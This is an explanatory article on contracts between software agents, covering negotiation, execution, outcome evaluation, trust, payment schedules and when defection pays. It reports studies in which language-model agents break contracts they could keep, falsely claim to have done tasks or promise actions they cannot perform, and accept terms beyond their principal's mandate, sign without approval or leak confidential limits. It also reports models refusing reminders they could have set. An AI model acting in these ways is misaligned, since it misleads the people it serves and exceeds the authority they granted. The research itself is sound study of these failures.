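# The three phases of a contract between agents: negotiation, execution and outcome evaluation, and where defection can occur

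## The three phases and what each one settles

A contract between software agents is an agreement under which one agent does work for another, usually for payment. A software agent is a program that acts on behalf of a person or organisation and makes some decisions itself, such as which offer to accept or how to do a job. Computer scientists have studied agents that hire one another since at least 1980, first in networks of sensors and processors and later in electronic markets. Agents built on large language models, which can bargain in ordinary language and work through long tasks, have revived interest in the subject. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) propose open markets where an agent advertises a task, other agents or people bid for it, and the two sides discuss the specification before either commits.

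Either agent can break a contract after agreeing to it. The agent doing the work may take the money and stop, or deliver something worse than it promised, and the agent that ordered the work may refuse to pay. *Devising a Trust Model for Multi-Agent Interactions Using Confidence and Reputation* (Ramchurn, Jennings and colleagues, 2004) splits such a contract into three phases: negotiation, execution and outcome evaluation. The paper is about computational trust, the methods a program uses to estimate whether another program will keep its word.

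### The parties and their contract

The client is the agent that commissions a task and pays for it, and the contractor is the agent that carries it out. Each acts on behalf of a principal, which is a person or organisation. Kollingbaum and Norman point out in *Supervised Interaction* that deals between the programs are in effect contracts between human organisations, which will have to answer for them. Economists use the word "principal" a little differently. In their "principal-agent problem", the principal is whoever delegates a task, and the problem is that the agent who accepts it has motives of its own. Here, a deal between two software agents has two principals, one on each side, who may never have heard of each other.

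Suppose a client hires a contractor to label a set of images in four equal batches. The labels are worth 160 to the client, or 40 a batch. Producing them costs the contractor 60, or 15 a batch. The two agree on a price of 100. If both do what they agreed, the client gains 160 − 100 = 60 and the contractor gains 100 − 60 = 40.

Price is one issue in this contract. An issue is any single item that the parties can negotiate, and the number of batches, the delivery date and the accuracy of the labels are others. Ramchurn and colleagues define a contract as a set of issues with a value for each:

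$$O = \{x_1 = v_1,\; x_2 = v_2,\; \dots,\; x_n = v_n\}$$

Here each $x$ is an issue and each $v$ is the value the parties agreed for it, so the labelling contract contains "price = 100" and "batches = 4". In the formal version, each party also receives a part of $O$ to carry out, and the parts together make up all of $O$. The contractor's part is the labelling, and the client's is the payment.

Utility is a number that expresses how good a result is for a particular agent. In the labelling example, it is measured in money. Ramchurn and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 1, with a separate utility function for each issue, because a client may care a lot about lateness and very little about something else, and these preferences may change by next month. Their example is a travel package that is worth more in summer than in winter. A contract's expected utility is the value an agent assigns to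 it in advance, averaged over its possible outcomes.

Defection means choosing to break an agreement because breaking it is more profitable than keeping it. Suppose the client has paid the full 100 in advance and the contractor stops after the third batch. The contractor saves the 15 that the last batch would have cost and finishes with 55 instead of 40. The client has paid 100 for labels worth 120 and finishes with 20 instead of 60. The client loses 40 while the contractor gains only 15, so the deal as a whole produces 75 instead of 100.

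A missing batch is not always a defection. According to Ramchurn and colleagues, an agent may fail to meet the other's expectations because it cannot meet them, does not want to, or does not know about them. The last reason arises because clients expect things that nobody wrote down. In the paper's example, a buyer assumes that goods will arrive in gift paper because every seller in its own country wraps them that way, but a foreign seller sends a plain carton. Only the unwilling agent defects, while "non-performance" covers any shortfall, whether chosen or not. What the client should do next depends heavily on whether the contractor defected, but this is hard for the client to tell, because it sees the same three batches whether the contractor's software crashed or the contractor chose to stop.

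### What goes into each phase and what comes out

Each agent enters the negotiation with its own utility function and a range of values it would accept on each issue. The client also brings what it knows about the contractor's past conduct. The negotiation produces the contract and the expected utility that each side assigns to it. A client that assumes the contractor will complete the work honestly will value the labelling contract at 60, while a client that doubts the contractor will value the same terms lower.

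Execution starts from the contract and ends with a set of facts, which Ramchurn and colleagues write as $O'$. This set contains the same issues as $O$, with the values they actually took. For example, if $O$ had "batches = 4", $O'$ may have "batches = 3". In their account, this is the phase in which the contracted agent can defect.

In outcome evaluation, the client compares $O'$ with $O$, calculates the utility it actually got (20 in the case of the missing batch, against the 60 it was counting on) and judges the contractor. It then stores the contract and the outcome as a pair, along with the date, the rules that applied and its own preferences at the time. The client uses such records and other agents' reports to estimate how far it can trust the contractor when they next negotiate.

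Negotiation settles what will count as doing the job, execution determines what happens, and evaluation determines what the client believes happened. That belief can differ from what happened because, as Ramchurn and colleagues point out, the client judges performance as it perceives it. A client that never checks the labels may credit the contractor with four good batches when two of them are guesswork.

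### Why a trust model needed the division

The introduction to the 2004 paper covers the three phases in a single sentence. The paper's goal is a trust model for what it calls open environments, where agents with different owners come and go and nothing physically prevents an agent from breaking a contract. It defines trust as the expectation that a partner will cooperate when defecting would be more profitable for it. This demanding definition excludes a partner that behaves well because it has no alternative.

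Trust of this kind requires three things, which the phases supply in order: an agreement against which the client can measure conduct, a period in which the contractor could profit by breaking it, and an inspection of the result. Because of the second requirement, the model leaves some terms out of the contractor's record when it computes trust. These are the terms that an institution guarantees with a penalty matching the client's loss. A contractor that delivers on time under such a penalty has given no evidence of what it would do without one.

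Before its next contract, a client can use the resulting estimate to choose a contractor, decide which values to accept when negotiating, and decide how much to write down. If the client trusts the contractor, it can leave more terms implicit and spend less time negotiating guarantees.

The division predates 2004. Ramchurn, Jennings and colleagues gave it in almost the same words in *A Computational Trust Model for Multi-Agent Interactions based on Confidence and Reputation*, at a 2003 workshop on deception, trust and fraud. For most of that paper they called the two parties "manager" and "contractor". They said they had run out of time to simulate the model, and the 2004 version again left simulation to future work. Neither paper tests the three phases. The phases are a working description needed to explain what trust is about, and they should be judged by whether they help locate failures.

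### Two other ways to divide the work

*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) used the names "manager" and "contractor" much earlier, in a scheme for computers in a network to share out the parts of a large problem. In one simulated application, the network had to map vehicle traffic over a wide area. Some of the computers, or nodes, could process data but had no sensors, and others had sensors but little processing power. A processing node that needed data acted as a manager and announced the task to the network. The announcement included a short description of the task, the nodes eligible to bid, what a bid should contain and a deadline. Sensor nodes ranked the announcements they received and sent a bid to the nearest manager. The manager then chose a set of bidders that covered its area with a suitable mix of sensors, and sent each of them an award. These contractors could send interim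 reports while they worked, and finished by sending a final report with the results. A contractor could also split its task and contract parts of it to other nodes, becoming a manager itself.

Announcement, bid and award correspond to the negotiation phase, although there is no price and no bargaining. The reports belong to execution. The Contract Net has no step at which the manager checks whether the contractor kept its side of the agreement. Smith's manager monitors the task and processes the results, and if a contractor fails, the manager announces the task again and awards it to another node. That was reasonable, because the nodes in Smith's network all work on the same problem and have no separate interests, so a contractor can break down but has no reason to cheat. Smith weighed making bids binding against letting nodes refuse awards, and his concern about refusals was the extra message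 traffic, not that nodes might back out for their own gain.

Kollingbaum and Norman have the opposite worry, that existing systems for managing contracts tend to assume no agent will misbehave. Their agents belong to separate organisations that trade in electronic markets. They add a third agent, the authority, which both sides trust. It witnesses the contract and can sanction a party that breaks it. They also have three phases, but these are registration, negotiation and execution.

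During registration, the customer and the supplier (client and contractor, in the terms used here) agree on an authority, a method of negotiation and a contract template. The template is an outline of obligations, permissions and sanctions with blanks to fill in. Kollingbaum and Norman think lawyers should write these templates, because drafting a sound contract from scratch is too hard for programs and arguably the wrong job for them. Negotiation fills in the blanks, such as price, quality and delivery date. The authority then supervises execution. In their worked example, which follows the letter of credit that banks use in trade, the customer deposits the money with a bank, the supplier delivers the goods, and the bank pays the supplier. If the goods miss the deadline, the bank may withhold the deposit. This is a form of escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until some condition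 is met.

Supervised interaction has no separate phase for evaluating the outcome. The authority judges during execution, whereas in the account of Ramchurn and colleagues the client judges afterwards. Registration is the more interesting difference, because it requires the two sides to settle who will judge before they agree on a price. The 2004 division has no such step because it already assigns judgement to the client.

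The more recent *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) divides the phases differently. A contract starts as a draft, becomes active and ends as fulfilled, violated, expired or terminated. Software tracks the agent's spending and tests the success criteria during the work, so evaluation happens automatically as part of execution. Ye and Tan are more concerned with waste than with dishonesty. They open with a team of agents that spent eleven days in a loop of asking each other for clarification, at a cost of $47,000. Nobody defected, but no contract set a limit at which the work had to stop.

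### The client as judge

In the sentence that introduces the three phases, only the contracted agent has opportunities to defect, and the client assesses the result. This was a natural choice because Ramchurn and colleagues were building a tool for an agent that has to decide whom to hire, and such an agent needs to predict contractors' behaviour rather than its own.

The assumption is doubtful as a description of contracts in general, and the paper's own formal definition suggests otherwise, because it gives the client part of the contract to carry out as well. Suppose that payment in the labelling deal falls due only after the fourth batch. A client that then refuses to pay finishes with a gain of 160 instead of 60, and the contractor loses the 60 it has spent. *Trust in multi-agent systems* (Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings, 2004), a survey from the same year, includes failure to pay the seller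 among its examples of defection, along with late delivery and poor goods. Kollingbaum and Norman's contracts bind both sides, since they consist of one-way commitments by the supplier to deliver and by the customer to pay.

Writers on language-model agents have mostly taken the even-handed view. Tomašev and colleagues argue that a contract should protect the agent doing the work as rigorously as the client, with compensation if the client cancels and a right to renegotiate when circumstances change. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) introduces ContractSim, a test in which two agents negotiate a catering contract and then perform it over weeks that alternate between payment and production. Both agents act during performance, so either can break the contract.

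The assumption also makes the client the judge, and a client that still holds the money when it evaluates the work can gain by rejecting it. The client can wait for four good batches, declare the labels unacceptable and keep both the labels and the 100.

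## Negotiation: how a contract gets its expected utility

A client that receives an offer has to accept it, refuse it or make a counter-offer. To decide, it needs to know what the offer is worth. The simplest method is to score each term separately and add up the scores.

### Adding up the issues

Ramchurn and colleagues define the utility of a contract $O$ as a weighted sum over its issues:

$$U(O) = \sum_{x \in X(O)} w_x \, U_x(v_x), \qquad \sum_{x} w_x = 1$$

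Here $X(O)$ is the set of issues in the contract and $v_x$ is the value the parties agreed for issue $x$. The function $U_x$ turns that value into a utility between 0 and 1, and the weight $w_x$ is how much the issue matters to the agent. Because the weights add up to 1, the contract's utility is also between 0 and 1.

Suppose the client in the labelling deal cares about accuracy, delivery time and price, in that order:

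| Issue | Agreed value | Weight | Utility | Weight × utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Delivery | 3 days | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| Price | 100 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Total | | | | 0.79 |

The score of 0.79 is useful mainly for comparison with the score of another offer or of no deal. Suppose the contractor offers to lower the price to 80 if it can have five days. If the client gives five days a utility of 0.5 and a price of 80 a utility of 0.7, the new offer scores 0.45 + 0.15 + 0.14 = 0.74, and the client should refuse. With four days, at a utility of 0.7, the offer scores 0.80 and the client should accept. The contractor has its own weights, and if it values one more day at more than 20, both sides prefer the new terms.

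The sum is correct only if the issues are independent, meaning that the utility of one does not depend on the value of another. Ramchurn and colleagues state this assumption in passing, but real contracts often violate it. Suppose the client starts training a model on day four and cannot use labels that arrive later. Late labels score 0 on delivery time, but the contract's total is still 0.45 + 0 + 0.10 = 0.55 because accuracy and price get full marks. A client that relied on the formula would choose these useless labels over a less accurate set that scores 0.50 and arrives on time.

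Richer utility functions can express such dependencies. *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* (2025) generalises the weighted sum, for a bundle of yes-or-no issues sold at a price, to issues that depend on one another in arbitrarily complex ways. These functions take more computation to use. In *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines* (2011), two agents bargain over a whole package of issues at once. When their utilities are additive, an exact method finds the best trade-offs, and the agents settle on a Pareto-optimal package, meaning that no other package would help one side without hurting the other. When their utilities are nonlinear, the agents can only approximate the trade-offs, and the package they reach may not be Pareto optimal.

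### Terms that nobody wrote down

The formula covers only the issues in the contract, so it leaves out unwritten expectations such as the buyer's gift paper. Ramchurn and colleagues handle these with rules that an agent applies to the signed terms. If certain issues have certain values, the agent expects some other issue to have a certain value too. In one of their examples, a customer pays an internet provider £100 for a line with a high guaranteed quality of service. The contract does not mention protection against denial-of-service attacks, in which an attacker floods a line with traffic until it stops working, but the customer has a rule that a line of this price and quality comes with that protection.

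Some rules hold for every agent in a society. Others hold only within a group, such as British retailers who all accept returns for 14 days, or only within the institution where the two agents trade. If $O^{a}_{exp}$ is the set of everything that agent $a$'s rules add to a contract, then $a$'s expanded contract is

$$O^{a}_{+} = O \cup O^{a}_{exp}$$

The other party also has an expanded contract, which may be different, so two agents can sign identical terms but have different understandings of what they agreed to.

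In the labelling deal, suppose labelling firms in the client's industry always delete a customer's images after a job, so the client takes deletion for granted, but the contractor comes from an industry without this custom. If the client gives deletion a weight of 0.2 and shrinks the other three weights in proportion, the written terms contribute 0.8 × 0.79 = 0.63, and deleting the images adds another 0.2. The client therefore values the contract at 0.83, but gets only 0.63 if the contractor does everything it promised and keeps the images.

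The client can close this gap by making deletion an explicit issue in the negotiation, which takes time and may mean accepting a worse price. It can also trade within an institution that already requires deletion and fines anyone who breaks the rule. Ramchurn and colleagues treat only institutional rules as guaranteed.

### From the signed value to the expected value

The contract scores 0.79 if it goes to plan, but its expected utility also includes the other possible outcomes. Suppose the client thinks there is an 80% chance of getting the promised accuracy of 95% and a 20% chance of getting only 85%, which has a utility of 0.4. The expected utility of the accuracy term is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80, and that of the whole contract falls from 0.79 to 0.74.

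The effect is easier to see in money, with a contractor that either delivers all four batches or delivers nothing. The client pays the full 100 in advance, and the contractor delivers with probability $p$. The client gains 60 if the labels arrive and loses 100 if they do not, so its expected gain is

$$60p - 100(1-p) = 160p - 100$$

This is positive only if $p$ is above 0.625. That threshold is the price divided by the value of the labels (100/160), so a client that pays more in advance needs a more reliable contractor.

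If the client pays on delivery instead, its expected gain is $60p$. Non-delivery now costs it no money, although it may lose time and the chance to hire someone else. The contractor now bears the risk, since it spends 60 on the work before receiving anything. If the client pays with probability $q$, the contractor's expected gain is $40q - 60(1-q) = 100q - 60$, so it should sign only if $q$ is above 0.6.

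| When the client pays | Client gains on average if $p$ is above | Contractor gains on average if $q$ is above |
|---|---|---|
| 100 in advance | 0.625 | 0 |
| 50 in advance, 50 on delivery | 0.45 | 0.2 |
| 100 on delivery | 0 | 0.6 |

Each column assumes that the agent doing the calculation intends to keep its side of the deal. Splitting the payment requires some trust from both agents, but less than either would need if it carried all the risk.

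The table treats $p$ as fixed for a given contractor, which is too simple. The payment schedule also changes how much the contractor gains by abandoning the job, so a client that estimated $p$ from jobs it paid for on delivery should not reuse that estimate for a job it pays for in advance.

### Bargaining under doubt

An agent that doubts its partner can refuse the deal or ask for a different price. In *Contracting With Uncertain Level Of Trust*, Braynov and Sandholm (2002) model a negotiation between a buyer and a seller who has to judge how far to trust the buyer. They prove that the total gain, the amount of trade and each side's utility are highest when the seller's trust equals the buyer's actual trustworthiness. A market in which agents trust one another exactly as much as each deserves is as efficient as one in which everybody is completely trustworthy. Trusting the buyer less than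 it deserves can reduce efficiency a lot.

A market with some cheating can do as well as one with none if prices take the cheating into account. In the labelling deal, suppose the client owes the money on delivery but pays only 80% of the time, and the contractor knows this. The contractor can ask for 125 instead of 100. On average it then receives 0.8 × 125 = 100, as it would from an honest client at the old price, so the expected gains are still 60 for the client and 40 for the contractor. But if the contractor wrongly believes that the client pays only half the time, it has to ask for 200 to expect the same 100. The client knows that it will pay 80% of the time, so it expects to spend 160 on labels that are worth 160 to it, and it turns the deal down.

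A higher price can make up for missed payments because a missed payment only moves money from one side to the other. A missed delivery does more damage because it destroys the 100 that the deal would have produced for the two sides together, which no price can restore.

Braynov and Sandholm also prove that contracts with advance payment maximise the total gain and the amount of trade. This fits a market where the client might not pay, since a contractor that already has the money doesn't face that risk. Where the contractor might not do the work, paying in advance moves the risk onto the client. They also define a contract under which agents gain nothing by lying about their trustworthiness. Without a contract like this, a client that pays 80% of the time would claim to pay always, and the contractor would have no reason to believe any client.

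A contract can also lose its value when both agents are honest, because circumstances change after they sign. The contractor's machines may fail, or a better job may turn up. In *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001), the parties agree at the start on a penalty for each side. Either agent can then leave the contract at any time by paying its penalty to the other.

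Suppose the contractor has a one-in-four chance of being offered another job before the labelling starts. It would gain 200 from that job, but has time for only one of the two. Under a binding contract, it has to turn the offer down, so it gains 40 and the client gains 60. If the contract instead lets the contractor cancel for a penalty of 80, it will cancel when the offer comes, pay the penalty and keep 120. Its expected gain rises from 40 to 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 120 = 60. The client's expected gain also rises, from 60 to 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 80 = 65, because the penalty is more than it would have gained from the labels. Cancelling is not defection here, since the contract allows it.

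Sandholm and Lesser analyse the harder case in which both agents may want to leave. Each has a reason to wait, because an agent whose partner cancels first is freed from the contract and collects the penalty. They may therefore keep a contract that both would rather drop. Sandholm and Lesser show that, even so, the right to leave can raise both parties' expected payoffs and make possible some deals that no binding contract would.

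### Valuing a contract in ordinary language

All of these calculations begin with a list of issues or a fixed set of outcomes. Language-model agents write their contracts in prose, with schedules, conditions and gaps, and nobody gives them a utility for each clause. To value such a contract, an agent must work out how the two sides would carry it out. ContractSim, the catering test that Sajja and colleagues built, includes a method for doing this exactly, to score the contracts that models agree to.

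The method treats a contract as a restriction on what the two parties may do. A policy is a complete plan that specifies an agent's action in every situation it might meet, and a joint policy is a pair of such plans, one for each party. A contract $\omega$ allows some joint policies and rules out the rest. Let $\tau$ stand for everything that happens during the weeks of work, and let $C^\omega(\tau)$ be 1 if the terms held throughout and 0 if they did not. The satisfaction probability of a joint policy $\pi$ is the average of that number over the ways events may turn out:

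$$P_{sat}(\pi, C^{\omega}) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\,C^{\omega}(\tau) \mid \pi\,\right]$$

A joint policy complies with the contract if this probability is at least $1 - \epsilon$. Sajja and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.05 because a caterer whose ingredients may spoil cannot promise anything with certainty. This form can include conditional terms, such as a smaller payment after a short delivery, which are awkward to write as one value per issue. A separate language model translates the prose into the formal terms. Sajja and colleagues checked its translations of the final agreements by hand and found no errors.

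The value of the contract to party $i$ is then its expected utility when both parties follow a policy of conditional compliance, $\pi^{RCC}$:

$$U_i(\omega) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,u_i(\tau; \theta_i) \mid \omega, \pi^{RCC}\,\right]$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the party's private information, such as its costs. Under conditional compliance, each side keeps the contract only as long as it sees the other keep it.

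This valuation leaves out deliberate defection by design. In the labelling example, the probability $p$ depends on both whether the contractor can deliver and whether it will choose to. ContractSim's valuation includes only the first and assumes that a contractor that can deliver will do so. This assumption can affect whether a deal appears worth signing. If a contractor is able to deliver 90% of the time and willing to 70% of the time, and the two are independent, it delivers with probability 0.63. This is barely above the 0.625 that a client paying in advance needs.

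Sajja and colleagues assume willingness partly because game theory doesn't give such a contract a single value. Games of this kind have many equilibria, or stable combinations of strategies, and in some of them nobody trades. Sajja and colleagues also prove that an agent that can bind itself to a plan does best by planning to comply, if the other party can see the plan before signing. A labelling contractor gains 40 if it visibly plans to deliver, but gets no contract and gains 0 if it visibly plans to take the 100 and do nothing.

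The proof covers only breaches that would leave the victim worse off than having no deal. A client that foresees the contractor stopping after the third batch still gains 20 by signing, so the contractor can plan this breach openly and finish with 55 instead of 40. Sajja and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that repeated business or other outside incentives may be needed to prevent such breaches.

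For comparison with the language models, they programmed a simple negotiator that follows a concession rule. At each turn $t$ it has a target, the lowest value it will currently accept:

$$\eta(t) = \underline{\eta} + (\bar{\eta} - \underline{\eta})\left(1 - (t/t_{max})^{1/\beta}\right)$$

The negotiator's target starts at an ambitious level $\bar{\eta}$ and falls to $\underline{\eta}$, the value of having no deal, at the deadline $t_{max}$. $\beta$ sets how early it falls. If the other side's last offer meets the target, the negotiator accepts it. Otherwise it proposes a contract worth its target or slightly more. In the tests, $\beta$ was 5 and the deadline was 100 turns, so negotiators conceded quickly. A labelling client that started with a target gain of 90, and would gain nothing without a deal, would lower its target to 33 after ten turns and 12 after fifty.

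### What three language models agreed to

In ContractSim's main setting, a customer with a budget of $200 needs at least one pizza, one pasta and one soup in each of five production weeks, and a caterer makes them from mozzarella, basil and tomatoes. Two of the six environments have no uncertainty. In the two hardest, mozzarella costs either $1 or $3, up to half of an ingredient order may not arrive, and up to two units of each ingredient spoil every week. Only the caterer knows how likely these outcomes are.

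Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol negotiated in all nine combinations of customer and caterer, three times in each environment. Of these 162 negotiations, 159 ended in agreement. The average satisfaction probability was 90.0%, though only 77.4% of the contracts reached the 95% standard. Both sides could expect to gain from 84.9% of the contracts. In the other 15.1%, at least one side could expect to do worse than if it had made no deal.

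Companies already face this risk. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports that Walmart uses language-model agents from the firm Pactum to negotiate small purchasing contracts with thousands of suppliers. The paper lists money lost on deals worse than no deal among the costs that buyers of such systems should measure. The share of negotiations that end in agreement, 98.1% in ContractSim, does not measure these losses.

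In the four less uncertain environments, all nine pairings of models reached contracts that on average benefited both sides. In the two most uncertain, seven of nine pairings did so when the customer valued the food highly, but only three of nine did when it valued the food less. Thin margins probably explain the difference, because a small error in estimating costs turns a contract with little surplus into a loss.

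Some errors were more basic. Depending on the model, 11% to 31% of the proposals it made as caterer were over budget or contained arithmetic errors, compared with at most 3.5% of those it made as customer. Caterers also turned down an earlier workable offer that was better for them than the final contract in 14% to 32% of their agreements, depending on the model, and customers did so in up to 28%.

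The simple concession negotiator reached better contracts than the models did, and its lead grew as uncertainty increased. As customer, it assumes that every dish will arrive, and as caterer, it uses average prices and ignores spoilage. The comparison favours it somewhat, because Sajja and colleagues plot the best reliable contracts it reached over many runs with different fallback values, whereas each point for the language models is an average of three negotiations. Still, the comparison shows that agents could reach good contracts without sharing their private information.

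Part of the problem was that the models left out contingency clauses, which specify what happens when something goes wrong, unless prompted to include them. ContractSim can score clauses that let the caterer substitute one dish for another, carry a shortfall over to the next week, or accept a smaller payment after a short delivery. By its calculations, contracts with such clauses can be worth more to both sides at the same level of reliability.

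Sandholm and Lesser give three reasons why contingency clauses are hard for automated agents: the principal may not know everything that could happen, the number of combinations to provide for grows very quickly, and a party may lie about an event that only it can see. Lying is hardly a problem with ContractSim's clauses, because they depend on the number of dishes delivered, which both sides can count. The clauses are also few and ordinary, so complexity probably doesn't explain why the models omit them. When Sajja and colleagues prompted the models to add contingencies, they did, but the satisfaction probability barely improved, so writing a useful clause is apparently harder for the models than knowing to include one.

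The valuations all assume that both sides will then try to keep the contract. In the performance half of the same study, the models often broke contracts they could have kept, so an agent that kept its contracts could expect less than these figures suggest.

### Promises without the means to keep them

A language model may also promise something it has no way of doing. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) defines an empty commitment as a promise to act later that the agent's tools and operating set-up give it no way to carry out. The paper's standard example is a chatbot that promises a reminder for tomorrow but will not run again until the user writes to it. Other promises fail because the agent lacks a tool (it offers to send an email but has no email access) or because they depend on a person the agent cannot instruct.

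Tang and colleagues gave models 293 requests such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning." When the models had no tools and no information about their own set-up, four small open-weight models failed in 45.9% of their responses. They made an empty commitment in 37.2% and falsely claimed to have already done something in 8.7%. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, failed in 4.4%. It usually said it could not do the task, or explained how the user could arrange it.

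The small models' failure rate depends on the choice of requests and on an automatic checker. Just over half of the requests came from templates that Tang and colleagues wrote, and models failed on those about twice as often as on requests from real voice-assistant commands. The checker tended to count too many failures, but after a strict correction the small models' rate is still at least 31.5%. The checker was GPT-6.1 Sol, which also graded its own answers.

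The experiment is about assistants and their users, but a contractor can make the same mistake with a client. Suppose the labelling contractor promises to correct any wrong labels that the client reports over the following month, but its program shuts down once it has delivered the fourth batch. However much the client valued that term, the chance of receiving it was zero when the two signed. The contractor has no plan to cheat and may have an excellent record on jobs without a correction period. Unlike a future defection, the client can detect this failure during the negotiation by asking which tools the contractor has and whether it will still be running next month.

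Giving a model the right tool removes most of these failures but adds a new one. When the small models had a scheduler, their failure rate fell to 14.8%, but they didn't use it for 7.6% of the promises that needed it. Tang and colleagues call such promises "unanchored". A contractor could keep an unanchored promise, but it has done nothing to ensure it will.

They also tried three remedies. Stating plainly in the prompt what the model could and could not do reduced failures from 45.9% to 25.0% without tools, but made no difference with a scheduler. Adding firm instructions to use the tool or decline worked better without tools, but with a scheduler the models began to refuse reminders they could have set. Checking each reply and having the model rewrite the faulty ones worked best. This cut the failure rate by 42.5 percentage points without tools and by 12.5 with a scheduler, and caused few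 extra refusals. The rewritten reply still does not set the reminder, but it no longer promises to. This is an improvement for the client, who can value the contract without that term and look elsewhere for the reminder.

### Deals outside the mandate

An agent's expected utility is supposed to reflect what its principal wants. The principal usually expresses this through a mandate, which limits what the agent may agree to. The labelling client's principal might let it pay up to 90 without asking, require approval for prices between 90 and 110, and forbid anything higher. The agreed price of 100 would then need approval. If the client signs without asking, it exceeds its authority, even if it negotiated well by its own calculation.

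*Faithful Delegates* (Liu, 2026) tested language models under mandates of this form. In its benchmark, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, an agent negotiates for a simulated principal against a programmed opponent in disputes and sales such as refunds, medical bills and second-hand goods. The agent can ask its principal for approval at any time, but asking uses one turn. In 30% of the situations the principal tightens the limit partway through, and in 10% of the scenarios no acceptable deal exists and the agent should walk away. An episode counts as a faithful success if the agent reaches the right outcome without exceeding its authority, accepting terms beyond the limit or revealing confidential information.

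Across 17 open-weight models, faithful success ranged from 6% to 75%. A simple rule-based agent, which Liu wrote with some inside knowledge of how the scenarios work, achieved 92%. The models reached 13,755 agreements, 48% of which involved at least one breach of duty.

Many of these breaches were leaks, in which the terms of the deal may still have been within the mandate. Depending on the model, agents accepted terms worse than the principal's limit in 1% to 26% of episodes. They signed without the necessary approval, or shared a protected document without it, in 2% to 23%. They revealed the limit to the opponent in 2% to 80%. Of the agreements reached after the principal had tightened the limit, 13% met only the old limit.

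An agent that reveals its limit can still keep to it, but will get a worse price. If the labelling client mentions that it can go up to 110, a sensible contractor will ask for 110, and the client's gain falls from 60 to 50. Liu measured this effect by taking an existing strategy and adding only a sentence that disclosed the limit. The rule-based agent had been winning 70% of the available gain beyond its principal's limit, and with the extra sentence it won none. This is close to a worst case, because Liu programmed the opponent to exploit any disclosed limit fully, which today's language models often fail to do. The tests also left out the strongest commercial models.

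Liu tested remedies on only one model. Adding a checklist of duties to the prompt made no significant difference to faithful success. Ordinary code that checked every binding step against the mandate stopped nearly all the unauthorised agreements, but it didn't stop the leaks because it didn't check the agent's messages.

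## Execution: the moments when walking away pays

The agents exchange money and labels during execution, not when they sign the contract. They carry out the terms step by step. The client pays 25, the contractor delivers a batch of labels, and they repeat this until the client has paid 100 for four batches. Each step puts the exchange in a new state, and either agent can stop in any state. How much an agent would gain by stopping depends on the payment schedule.

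### When both agents will carry on

Suppose the contractor has delivered $b$ batches and the client has paid $m$. If the exchange stops there, the client has gained $40b - m$ and the contractor $m - 15b$. If it runs to the end, the client gains 60 and the contractor 40. An agent's gain from leaving is what it has gained so far minus what it would have gained by the end. For example, a contractor that has been paid the full 100 gains 15 by stopping after the third batch.

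Leaving can also cost an agent something, such as a penalty, its reputation or future business. This is its exit cost. Sandholm and Wang (2002), in *(Im)possibility of Safe Exchange Mechanism Design*, give a condition for two agents to complete an exchange without a third party. There must be at least one path from start to finish along which neither agent's gain from leaving ever exceeds its exit cost:

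$$u_i(s) - u_i(s_{end}) \le e_i \quad \text{for both agents } i \text{ and every state } s \text{ on the path}$$

Here $u_i(s)$ is agent $i$'s utility if the exchange stops in state $s$, $u_i(s_{end})$ is its utility at completion, and $e_i$ is its exit cost. The condition is necessary and sufficient for completion in a subgame perfect equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, each agent has a plan, and neither could do better at any point by changing its own plan for the rest of the exchange. This excludes plans that depend on threats an agent would not carry out.

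The proof works backwards from the end. Suppose a path meets the condition, and each agent plans to follow it as long as the other has done so, and otherwise to leave. In the last state before completion, the agent whose turn it is compares finishing with leaving and paying its exit cost. The condition makes finishing at least as good, so both agents know that the exchange will finish once it gets that far. The same reasoning applies to the state before that, and so on back to the start. If instead every path contains a state where one of the agents gains more than its exit cost by leaving, that agent will leave when the exchange gets there, so no path reaches completion.

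The risk of defection during execution comes from the agent that is ahead. The other agent may be far behind and still have no reason to leave. For example, a client that has paid 100 in advance and received nothing is at −100, but leaving would only make that loss permanent.

### The last move

If leaving carries no penalty for either agent, no ordinary exchange can meet the condition. One agent has to make the last transfer. Just before it does, it has received everything it will get and still holds what it owes. It is better off keeping what it owes, so it leaves.

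The problem then spreads to earlier batches. Suppose the client pays 25 before each batch and can leave for free, while the contractor has an exit cost of 10. The contractor will not produce the fourth batch, because stopping saves it 15 and costs it only 10. The client foresees this and does not make the fourth payment, so the third batch becomes the last. After the third payment, the contractor will have 75 − 30 − 10 = 35 if it stops, but only 75 − 45 = 30 if it delivers the third batch, since no more money is coming. It therefore stops. The client foresees that too, and the same reasoning removes the second batch and the first. The deal, worth 100, fails because the exit cost is 5 less than the 15 that would have been enough.

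This collapse happens only if each agent knows the other's costs and expects the other to reason the same way. Agents that reason less thoroughly might complete three batches before one leaves.

A software agent may lose very little by abandoning a contract. Sandholm's *eMediator* gives the example of a shopping agent that disappears by killing its own process. The other party cannot sue unless it knows which person or company the agent was acting for. An agent has more to lose if it trades under a name that its principal wants to use again.

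### Splitting the exchange

The exit cost that the agents need depends heavily on the order of payments and deliveries:

| When the client pays | Contractor's largest gain from leaving | Client's largest gain from leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 100 before any work | 60, before the first batch | 0 |
| 25 before each batch | 15, before the last batch | 0 |
| 25 after each batch | 0 | 25, after the last batch |
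| 100 after all the work | 0 | 100, after the last batch |

For the client to feel safe, the contractor must stand to lose at least 60 by leaving if it is paid in full in advance, but only 15 if the money is split into four advance payments. Sandholm and Lesser (1995) introduced this way of splitting an exchange in *Equilibrium Analysis of the Possibilities of Unenforced Exchange in Multiagent Systems*. The two agents hand over goods and money in small parts, so that at every step each has more to gain from the rest of the exchange than from leaving with what it already has. Sandholm (1997), in *Unenforced E-commerce transactions*, recommends the method for agents that cannot identify each other or cannot go to court.

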